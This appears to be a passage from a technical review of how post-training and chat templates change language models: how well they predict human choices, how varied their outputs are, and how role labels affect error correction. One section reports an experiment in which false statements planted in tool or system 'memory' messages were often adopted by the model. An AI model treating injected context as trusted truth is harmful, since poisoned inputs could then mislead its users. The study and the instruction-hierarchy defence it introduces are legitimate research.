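B does worse because it assigns so little probability to refusing, which some people did. That near-certainty might not be a fault in an assistant advising someone whether to accept. Post-training rewards replies that people rate highly or that a program marks as correct, so it does little to preserve the model's estimate of how many people would have answered differently.

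A model can also correctly estimate that 60% of people would give an answer without giving that answer 60% of the time itself. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times as if it were a participant, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. For estimation, the model stated the percentages directly. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the real ones, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

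| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, chat | Estimation, base | Estimation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, and the chat models were better at estimation in two. But the base models did not emulate people very well. Their error was about the same as the error of 0.271 from assuming that all four answers are equally common. However, they clearly beat that assumption on a second measure, which penalizes a wrong answer less when it is next to the right one on the scale.

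The study can't show whether the template mattered, because the weights and the wording of the prompt changed along with it. The base models continued an interview with the labels "INTERVIEWER" and "PARTICIPANT", while the chat models received a system message telling them to simulate a participant.

The result for estimation fits an earlier one from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on population statistics. In every model family it compared, the instruction-tuned version matched or beat the base version overall, although it did worse on some individual tasks.

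### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and chat models from 23 families. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- Bargaining (1,788 decisions). Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that may lose value each round, and the person accepts or rejects.
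- Persuasion (3,180). Over 20 rounds, a seller describes a product that may be good or bad, and the person decides whether to buy it.
- Negotiation (1,182). A buyer and a seller exchange prices, and the person accepts, refuses or deals with someone else.
- Matrix games (3,900). In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma the person cooperates or defects, and in ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes the person tries to pick the same option as a partner with different tastes.

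The opponents were language models. Nobody told the participants this in the first three games, and in the matrix games they knew only that it was possible.

The models predicted people's decisions in games rather than playing themselves. Each model received the rules, the history of one game up to a decision, and the start of a JSON answer that stopped where the decision word belonged. Shapira and colleagues took the next-token probabilities of the decision words and used them to calculate the prediction. If "accept" had 54% and "reject" 36%, for example, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 60%. They then calculated the correlation between these predictions and the real decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison for that game. Correlation ignores any constant lean toward yes or no, so a chat model couldn't lose merely by being more agreeable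 than people.

They dropped a model pair from a game if either model gave the decision words less than 80% of its probability on average, because the division above is then unreliable. They also dropped the pair if both models' correlations were below 0.3.

| Comparison | Base wins to chat wins | Share won by base models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its native format | 213 to 22 | 91% |
| Native formats, without the two filters | 380 to 100 | 79% |
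| Both models on plain text | 5.0 to 1 | 83% |
| Both models in the chat model's template | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |

Some of the gaps were very wide. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, and the chat version had −0.03. But even 0.45, which was among the highest correlations any base model reached in that game, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in what people did.

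### Does the advantage lie in the weights?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the base models' advantage comes from their weights, not the prompt format. The last two rows of the table are good evidence that the weights matter, since each compares two models on identical input. The base models won even inside a template they had never been trained on.

The format may still make a difference, because the ratio is almost twice as high in native formats as in either control. Putting the base models into the template narrows the gap, and so does taking the chat models out of it. Taken at face value, this would mean that the template makes predictions worse for both kinds of model.

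However, the filters could produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't give the number of valid comparisons in either control, but we can estimate the number for plain text from its p-value. At a ratio of 5.0 to 1, the binomial test needs about 300 or more comparisons to reach a p-value below 10⁻³⁴. The native condition had 235, so the plain-text condition almost certainly included pairs that the native one left out.

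Some of the extra pairs probably come from chat models that avoid the decision words only inside their template. In the persuasion game, the base version of Gemma 3 27B gave those words 92% of its probability in its native format, while the chat version in its template gave them almost none. The filter therefore removed this pair from the native results, but the pair might have passed on plain text.

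The ratio depends heavily on which pairs remain. Dropping the correlation filter but keeping the probability filter gives the native condition 334 comparisons and lowers the ratio to 5.7 to 1, close to both controls. The results are therefore compatible with the template having no effect on this task or doing moderate harm. Publishing all four correlations for one fixed set of pairs would show which is right.

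The base models also depended on their format. They kept their advantage when the instructions were reworded, winning 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation across ten wordings. But when Shapira and colleagues replaced the JSON fragment with looser endings such as "Answer:", the base models' probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to less than 10%. The JSON fragment worked roughly as the template does for a chat model, by indicating what kind of text should come next.

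### Chat models do better without a history

In the first round of a game, the chat models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although the last two leads are small enough to be chance. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively.

Chat models also won on two other datasets. On 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, they won 57 to 14, or 4.1 to 1. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 or an 80% chance of $7, they won 62 to 28, or 2.2 to 1.

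Shapira and colleagues explain this with the difference between normative theories, which describe how people should act, and descriptive ones, which describe how they do. Post-training moves a model toward choices that raters approve of. This improves its predictions in simple games played once, where people stay fairly close to the textbook solution, but worsens them in long games, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. Consistent with this explanation, the chat models' predictions in the one-shot games were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Their average correlation with it was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

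Both boundary results have weaknesses. In the paper's table for the one-shot games, every model's correlation with human choices is between −0.13 and 0.16, so a filter at 0.3 would have removed them all. The 57 wins must come from another calculation, perhaps one that averages over versions of each game with the rows swapped. The lottery correlations are much higher, up to 0.82, but chat models don't lead in every family. Among the 32 Qwen pairs, the base model was ahead in 21 and the chat model in eight, with three ties at two decimal places. The chat models' overall lead on lotteries comes from the other families.

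A simpler explanation for the change after the first round is that the prompt then contains the person's own earlier decisions. A base model has learned to continue the pattern a document has set, so it may just be better at predicting that a buyer who has always refused after being cheated will refuse again. A chat model may treat each decision as a new question with a best answer. The base models still won 100 to 6 when the instructions described the player as someone out for personal gain, which fits this explanation better than the idea that chat models are too nice.

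Removing the history from later rounds would be a more direct test. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue, but at most five pairs per game passed the filters.

### Psychology experiments without the template

The second large study measured how much probability models gave to individual human responses. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session in order, including the instructions, what the person saw and each response. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a compound such as "seaplane" was a real word and another key if it wasn't.

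The score was the average negative log probability of the human responses, as in the example of models A and B. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.557. If the logarithms are natural, it typically gave the actual response a probability of about 21%.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. It was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small but consistent. If losses were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly picked loss from the chat model is higher than one from the base model about 53% of the time.

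The gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew over four generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap could have grown even if the newer chat models predict people as well as the older ones did.

For these results, Binz and colleagues gave every model the bare transcript instead of its native format, because the bare transcript produced the best fit even for models that have a template. The main finding therefore reflects a difference in the models' weights, not their templates. In a supplementary test, the researchers used the instruction-tuned models' templates, and the fit got worse in all three families, most of all in Qwen3. Post-training and the template both worsen the fit, so a study that used native formats would have found a larger gap and might have attributed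 all of it to post-training.

The comparison lacks a score for base models using the chat template. The methods section also doesn't specify which turn held the transcript, which could affect the result. If it was the user's turn, the human responses would be text that post-training usually leaves out of the loss. Human responses in the assistant's turn would instead conflict with what the model has learned about how an assistant replies.

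A chat model could score badly on this measure just by putting too much probability on one response, as model B did. Binz and colleagues therefore also checked how often each model's most probable response matched the person's. Greater certainty alone wouldn't change which response is most probable, but the post-trained models were less accurate on this test too. So they differ from people in which response they assign the highest probability, as well as in how high that probability is.

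The gap was present in every type of experiment, including choices between risky options, and was largest in reasoning and language tasks. The result for risky choices seems to conflict with the chat models' lead on lotteries in the other study, but two differences between the tests could explain this. The lottery study presented each problem alone and compared the prediction with the share of people who chose each option, whereas a Psych-201 transcript contains all of the person's earlier choices. If that history favours base models, they should do better on the transcripts. The lottery study also used native formats.

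### Ordinary text and reading times

The most direct test of a base model's original skill is how well it predicts human-written text. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) ran this test on models that are now old, as part of a study of reading, in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*. They gave each model single sentences as raw text and calculated its perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per word. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word.

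On the Dundee Corpus, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 76 as a base model and 153 as a chat model, which means the chat model typically gave each real word about half as much probability. Perplexity rose less in the larger models, from 78 to 112 for Llama 2 70B and from 78 to 93 for Falcon 40B. These tests used no template, so the weights themselves had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

Reading times are a less clear case. People tend to spend longer on words that are harder to predict, so a model whose surprisal tracks reading time predicts words somewhat as a reader does. Kuribayashi and colleagues measured how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of reading times over word length and frequency alone. They conclude that instruction tuning often makes the fit worse, and Binz and colleagues cite the study as showing that base models predict reading times better.

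The published scores are mixed. For surprisal, the instruction-tuned model did better in eight of the 14 comparisons. Both sizes of Falcon improved on both sets of texts, while the two GPT-3.5 models did worse than GPT-3 on both. The case against instruction tuning is stronger for two related measures, which use the model's uncertainty before the word appears. It also rests on the fact that models that predict text less well generally fit reading times better. Chat models predict text less well, but in 32 of 34 tests they fitted reading times worse than expected for a base model with the same perplexity.

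A better language model doesn't necessarily fit readers better. The smallest models in the study, with under 200 million parameters, had the best scores. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, later found that this was partly a result of looking only at a model's final layer. When they read next-word probabilities from the inner layers of 21 base models, the larger models fitted human data at least as well as the smaller ones. They tested no chat models, so a chat model's inner layers may still fit human data even if its output no longer does.

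Calibration is another skill that post-training can damage. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which calibration got worse over the stages of post-training, but the models are several generations old.

### Answering questions from documents

Base models have also beaten chat models at answering trivia questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages, a task that people normally give to assistants. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compares base models on plain text with chat models, with and without their templates. This gives every score in the two-by-two comparison except the one for base models with a template. The table shows accuracy in percent on one dataset, TriviaQA, with ten passages per question. Models had to support each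 answer with evidence from the passages and could write up to 200 tokens.

| Model | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.7 | 56.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 56.5 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 59.5 | 48.5 |

Here the template appears to lower scores more than the training does. Switching from the base model to the chat model on plain text lowered scores by 8 to 12 points, and adding the template lowered them by another 11 to 33.

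The test could reward a model for ignoring instructions. It used the same scoring as the later experiments by Mazuryk and colleagues, and the same instruction to write "NO-RES" when the answer was missing. Accuracy covered all the questions, including those for which the search had found nothing useful. On those, a model that obeyed the instruction scored zero, while one that ignored it and answered from memory could score a point. Cuconasu and colleagues also found that the templated models ignored the request to be brief and wrote long replies.

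The base models seldom declined to answer. With one passage, a shorter instruction and no template, the chat version of Llama 2 declined in 30% of the cases where it should have. The scoring penalised models for declining as instructed. This explains only part of the base models' lead, since they stayed ahead when Cuconasu and colleagues removed the option to decline.

Mazuryk and colleagues' results cast doubt on a general advantage for base models, because templated chat models did well once the answer was always present, the instruction was simpler and replies could be longer. But the study did not test base models under those conditions, so nobody has shown which kind would do better in a fair version of this test. The 2024 results also come from compressed models with at most 8 billion parameters.

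### Can more training restore the human pattern?

Post-training can also make models better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Centaur predicted human responses better on experiments outside its training data (average d = 0.28, standard error = 0.10). That gain is about twice the loss from ordinary post-training.

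Part of Centaur's gain may come from familiarity with the format, since the new experiments used the same kind of transcript and the same response markers as its training data. Centaur is also a specialist, so its success shows that training data and objective matter, but not that one set of weights can be both a good assistant and a good model of people.

Prompting takes less compute than training but has had less effect. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with an interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and other details where available. The effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02 in both base and instruction-tuned models.

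Further training can also make a model's written replies more like people's. *OdysSim* (2026), a project to build models that simulate human behaviour, compared human and model replies to 1,100 prompts. The human replies had a median length of 23 words, and 2.9% of them used Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. The median was 116 words for the chat version of Qwen3 4B and 83 for GPT-5.5, and 23% to 24% of their replies used Markdown. The project's own model, after further training on human behaviour, wrote shorter and plainer replies, close to the human ones.

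The training method matters as well as the data. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained two chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on replies that people had posted online. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the length and variety of the models' replies closer to those of the human replies. Instructions in the prompt shortened the models' replies but left large differences. A third method used pairs of replies to train each model to prefer the human reply to its own. With this method, Qwen hardly changed, and Llama's replies became shorter than the human ones. A likely reason is that the preference method rewards the model for moving away from its own replies, whereas ordinary fine-tuning rewards it for giving human replies the right probability.

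## Why are answers more alike inside the template?

Yun and colleagues had a chat model write 1,024 news headlines from the same short instruction, with and without its template. Without the template, the headlines covered sports, health, politics and other subjects, but with it they were overwhelmingly about science.

One explanation is that the template's markers lead the model to reuse the subjects and openings that usually followed them in post-training. Another is that training changes the weights in a way that makes answers more alike in any prompt format. Both are probably partly right.

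### Two measures of variety

Semantic diversity is the average distance in meaning between several answers to one prompt. A small language model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. With eᵢ for the embedding of answer i,

D = average over all pairs i < j of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose three answers compare time to a river, a stream and a thief. If the cosines are 0.9 for river and stream, 0.4 for river and thief, and 0.5 for stream and thief, the distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, and D is 0.4. If the third answer used another body of water instead of a thief, and its cosine with each of the others was 0.9, D would fall to 0.1.

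Label entropy suits requests with a short answer, such as a book recommendation. Another model reduces each answer to one label, such as a topic or a title. If P(k) is the share of answers with label k,

H = −Σₖ P(k) · ln P(k)

If eight of ten news stories are about science, one about sport and one about politics, H is 0.64. If there are two stories on each of five topics, H is ln 5, or 1.61. The exponential of H is easier to picture because it gives the number of equally common topics that would be just as varied, which is 1.9 for the first set and five for the second.

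Neither measure accounts for the quality of the answers, so a model that sometimes wrote nonsense could score well on both. Embeddings can also miss deeper similarities. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories became more alike in their emotional arcs and types of opening even when the training method was meant to preserve variety.

### Nine tasks with and without the template

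Yun and colleagues tested five chat models with 8 billion parameters or fewer: Llama 3, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3.5. They compared each model's answers under its full template with its answers to the bare instruction, without changing the weights, so the difference is T_chat, measured on variety instead of accuracy.

Each model answered 512 prompts ten times for the first six tasks in the table and gave 1,024 answers for the last three. The scores are averages over the five models, and the last column names any model whose answers were more varied in the template.

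| Task | Measure | Template | Bare instruction | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from given words (CommonGen) | Semantic diversity | 0.27 | 0.29 | Llama 3 |
| Explanations (ELI5) | Semantic diversity | 0.20 | 0.29 | None |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Semantic diversity | 0.22 | 0.33 | None |
| Stories from a premise (WritingPrompts) | Semantic diversity | 0.38 | 0.48 | None |
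| Story completion (ROCStory) | Semantic diversity | 0.25 | 0.43 | None |
| Story completion (Story Cloze) | Semantic diversity | 0.24 | 0.40 | None |
| News | Label entropy | 0.10 | 0.15 | Qwen2.5 |
| Travel recommendations | Label entropy | 2.07 | 3.14 | Tülu 3 |
| Book recommendations | Label entropy | 3.03 | 4.09 | Qwen2.5 |

The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The four exceptions are small, and in the largest, Qwen2.5's book recommendations scored 4.30 in the template and 4.09 without it. Even for Qwen2.5's news, the wording was more varied without the template, with 24.7% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 21.6% in the template.

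Yun and colleagues define their entropy scores as normalised, meaning H divided by the logarithm of the number of different labels. Such a score can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values as high as 4.83. The travel and book scores are probably plain entropies. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, Llama 3's book recommendations were as varied as four equally common titles with the template and 56 without it. The news scores seem to be on another scale, since they stay below 0.22 here but reach 2.36 elsewhere in the paper. Readers can safely compare the two formats within a row, but not one row with another.

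The gap also appeared at every Qwen3 size tested, with thinking mode off. In the news task, bare instructions led to more variation in length and sentence count too.

Some of the extra variety may come from text that doesn't answer the request. A chat model given plain text sometimes continues the question or adds another, as it did in several of the earlier tests. Such text is far in meaning from a normal answer, so it raises D. The published scores don't separate this effect from variety among answers to the same request.

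### Removing the markers in steps

To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues compared four formats:

1. The full template.
2. A fake template with the same layout but invented markers that the model had never been trained on.
3. The plain words "user:" and "assistant:", with no special tokens.
4. The bare instruction.

In tests of three models on three tasks, replacing the special tokens with invented ones increased variety only a little. Plain labels gave more variety than either template, but still much less than the bare instruction. So the special tokens can't be the whole cause, and a dialogue written in ordinary words is enough to narrow the answers.

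Both versions of the fake template still looked like a conversation with an assistant. Llama's kept the words "user" and "assistant", and Qwen's kept a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant. This may be why the invented markers made so little difference.

The last step also removes two cues at once, because the label "assistant:" both suggests who is writing and marks the start of a reply. Without it, the model may write a reply or something else. If half of its outputs were replies and half were clearly something else, that uncertainty alone would add ln 2, about 0.69, to the entropy of the whole output, even if the replies were no more varied than before. Counting only the outputs that answer the request would show how much of the last step's gain comes from more varied replies.

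### Narrow from the first words

The template narrows the choice of tokens from early in the answer. Yun and colleagues calculated the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each of the first 50 steps for 128 instructions. Entropy was lower with the template, especially near the beginning.

Early tokens matter most because every later token depends on them. Once a headline begins "Scientists discover", the story will almost certainly be about science, even if the rest of the wording varies widely.

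A related measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. An average of 0.69 gives a branching factor of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) used the branching factor to compare base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which has a chapter on the same work, concludes that post-training concentrates probability sharply at the start of an answer. But the chat models ran in their official templates, so they differed from the base models in both weights and format. The result agrees with Yun and colleagues' finding but can't show whether the template or the training causes this concentration.

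### Why temperature and creative prompts don't fully help

The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities before the software draws from them. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose one opening has a 99% chance and another has 1%. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, so the first opening still appears 91% of the time. Raising the temperature never changes the ranking of the options, and it also makes unsuitable tokens more likely.

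In Yun and colleagues' test, raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but much less in the template, so it didn't close the gap.

They also kept the template and asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to be creative. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the template and the bare instruction this request closed.

| Task | Template | Template with request | Bare instruction | Gap closed |
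|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.368 | 97% |
| ELI5 | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.300 | 69% |
| Natural Questions | 0.188 | 0.257 | 0.325 | 50% |
| WritingPrompts | 0.329 | 0.343 | 0.477 | 9% |
| ROCStory | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.377 | 16% |
| Story Cloze | 0.198 | 0.226 | 0.356 | 18% |
| News | 0.319 | 1.576 | 1.679 | 92% |
| Travel | 2.100 | 3.509 | 3.131 | More than all |
| Books | 2.154 | 0.954 | 3.229 | None |

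The request worked well for news and travel, where choosing a different subject or destination is enough. It did little for stories, where one would most want creativity, and it made book recommendations much less varied. Perhaps the word "creative" led the model to a few books that people often describe that way, but the paper doesn't list the titles.

### Fourteen models on one metaphor

Kwon and Zou (2026) later found a similar effect across models from different developers. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, they gave 14 models the instruction "Write a metaphor about time." Each model answered 50 times with its template and 50 times without it.

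With the templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver, as an earlier study had found. Without them, answers also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. So the template seems to make answers more alike across models as well as within each model.

Kwon and Zou's evidence is a plot of the answers' embeddings, reduced to two dimensions, in which the template-free answers are more spread out. They give no diversity score, and the plot pools all the models, so it doesn't show how much variety each model gained without the template. They also don't report how many of the template-free answers were metaphors about time. The result supports Yun and colleagues' finding but doesn't give a second estimate of the effect's size.

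In their main study, Kwon and Zou gave 16 models short openings with no topic, such as "Let's think step by step.", and collected 256,000 continuations. Inside the template, models often responded to such an opening by asking what the user wanted to think through. Without the template, they wrote about subjects from cooking to archaeology, but 6.8% of the outputs got stuck repeating a phrase. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

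In plain text, the models still produced some kinds of writing much more often than others. More than half of the outputs from OpenAI's gpt-oss models were about programming or mathematics, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. Removing the template therefore doesn't produce a neutral sample of everything a model could write.

### How much of the loss is in the weights?

Yun and colleagues' scores often differed more between models than between formats, which suggests that the weights matter a great deal. Their Tülu 3 model had been through instruction fine-tuning but not the later stages of post-training. Inside its template, it wrote more varied explanations than any of the other four models did on plain text (a semantic diversity score of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best of them). The same was true of three other tasks scored this way, and only Mistral did better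 on the remaining two.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through training. They used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model and versions saved after each stage of post-training. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the prompts came from 15 tasks. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

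| Line of models | Instruction fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the timing to the training data. The Think models learned from the outputs of only two other models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader set. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and then regained some of the variety that model had lost. Both lines still ended with about the same level of variety.

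The variety that remained was mostly in the wording. On stories, the final Think model used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

To test whether the answer format was responsible, Karouzos and colleagues prefilled an empty reasoning block, which turned off the Think models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write before an answer). They report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss is in the weights.

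The published scores partly contradict this. Without reasoning, the final Think model's average diversity stayed at 0.12 on the 12 tasks other than summarisation. But diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and rose substantially on both sets of news summaries. The summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the reference ones 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without, so some of the recovered variety may consist of mistakes.

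In this experiment, Karouzos and colleagues changed only the chain of thought. The empty reasoning block goes inside the assistant's turn, after the markers that Yun and colleagues suspect. Karouzos and colleagues did not compare the same weights with and without the chat template, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of the markers. They also tried only one change at the time of use, which isn't enough to support their broader conclusion that such changes can't solve the problem.

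The two findings are compatible. Training can narrow the replies a model has learned to give, and the markers can make it more likely to give one of them. Without the markers, the same weights would then produce more varied text, though not necessarily as varied as the base model's. Yun and colleagues' main experiment included no base models, so it didn't measure how much of the original variety comes back. Running Olmo 3's base and chat versions on the same tasks, with and without the template, would settle this if someone also checked the quality of the answers.

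### What the extra variety costs

Variety is useful when someone can choose among several answers or combine them. On grade-school maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, but taking the most common of its 16 answers raised its accuracy to 80%. The final Think model was right about 93% of the time on a single attempt and gained only 0.4 percentage points from the same method.

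But some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On the Python function test, the base model's semantic diversity was 0.41 across all its answers and 0.12 across the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues calculate that correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than a tenth of the decline in diversity on that test, compared with 83% on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

Dropping the template also lowered the quality of Yun and colleagues' fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval. The template still did better when only the best of several attempts counted, at every number of attempts up to 32, even though a more varied set of answers should give more chances of an unusually good one.

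That trade-off may not apply to a model that never had a template. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned and ran one version without markers. It scored best on AlpacaEval and was also more varied than the templated version on eight of the nine tasks. On the two story-completion tasks, though, its lead in variety was small (0.40 to 0.36 and 0.39 to 0.38), and much of the larger gain from simply removing the template may have come from text that wasn't a proper reply.

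## What does each role change?

Researchers test what a single role does by keeping the template and moving the same words from one role to another, because adding or removing the whole template changes several things at once.

### One mistake under four labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to point out a mistake when the mistake appears under someone else's role. While a model was solving problems step by step, they inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into its reasoning in the assistant's turn. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it failed to correct the mistake. Then they asked it to check its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong result.

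In the baseline condition, the false statement appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the others, the researchers added an exact copy before the audit request:

- in a user message, with nothing else in it
- in a tool message, as the output of a calculator
- in a system message, inside tags containing the word "memory"

Each combination of model and task had 30 problems. The same judge model, Qwen2.5 72B, decided whether each reply named the false statement and rejected it. The table gives the percentage of replies that did both.

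| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in system "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Phi-4 14B, maths | 20.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, maths | 30.0 | 96.7 | No tool role | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
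| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, maths | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B, maths | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice puzzles | 66.7 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 |

At least one kind of copy raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 rows. In the other two, gpt-oss on maths and Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice puzzles, the baseline was already high. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the mistake in all 57 trials, including the baseline ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

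### Was it the role?

Chen and colleagues think that post-training gives models plenty of practice responding to other roles but little practice disputing their own reasoning. When a copy of that reasoning comes from another role, the model has a separate claim to reject, a property they call addressability.

The final answers support part of this explanation. In the baseline on maths, Qwen2.5 72B reached the right answer in 76.7% of trials and Llama 3.3 70B in 70.0%, although they seldom or never mentioned the mistake, so they could evidently recalculate without comment. None of the copies significantly changed either model's accuracy. With the copy in "memory", Llama named the mistake in 86.7% of trials but answered correctly in only 56.7%. With the calculator's copy, it named the mistake in 3.3% and answered correctly in 86.7%. The label therefore mainly changed whether the models mentioned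 the mistake, and had little clear effect on whether they recovered from it.

Chen and colleagues tested which part of the label mattered by varying how they presented the copy to Qwen2.5 72B on the maths problems.

| Presentation of the copy | Mistake named (%) |
|---|---|
| No copy | 16.7 |
| Repeated in the model's own reasoning | 23.3 |
| In square brackets, without a role label | 33.3 |
| After the word "NOTE", without a role label | 36.7 |
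| In tags containing the letter x, without a role label | 40.0 |
| User message | 43.3 |
| Tool message | 43.3 |
| System message, tags with a nonsense word | 30.0 |
| System message, tags with "note" | 50.0 |
| System message, tags with "context" or "reference" | 53.3 |
| System message, tags with "retrieved" | 63.3 |
| System message, tags with "memory" | 70.0 |

Repetition alone explains little. A system message with a nonsense tag did no better than a pair of brackets, and changing the nonsense word to "memory" added 40 percentage points. With 30 problems, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the differences among results between 30% and 43% could be noise. For this model, setting the claim apart and giving it a meaningful name seem to have mattered more than the chat role. That fits the idea of addressability better than the paper's broader claim about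 role labels.

The Llama results are better evidence for an effect of the role, because the bare claim got 60.0% in a user message and 3.3% in a tool message. But a simple division between "self" and "outside" is too crude to explain this difference, since a calculator's output comes from outside the model, as a user's message does.

The size of the effect also depends on how the request is worded. Across five wordings of the audit request, the "memory" copy raised Qwen's rate by 6.7 to 53.3 points, averaging 31. The main experiment used the wording with the largest increase. The smallest increase came from a request to point out wrong values "by name", which may have supplied some of what the label otherwise provided.

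Chen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, on problems that the model had solved correctly. Qwen adopted a false statement about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from another role. The label may not explain all of this difference, because later reasoning steps also build on earlier ones. A one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised adoption of its false statements to 70%.

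### How developers rank the roles

A developer who moves an instruction from the user's turn to the system turn usually wants it to take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. They used conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicted a higher-ranked one, and trained the model to reply as it would have without the lower-ranked instruction.

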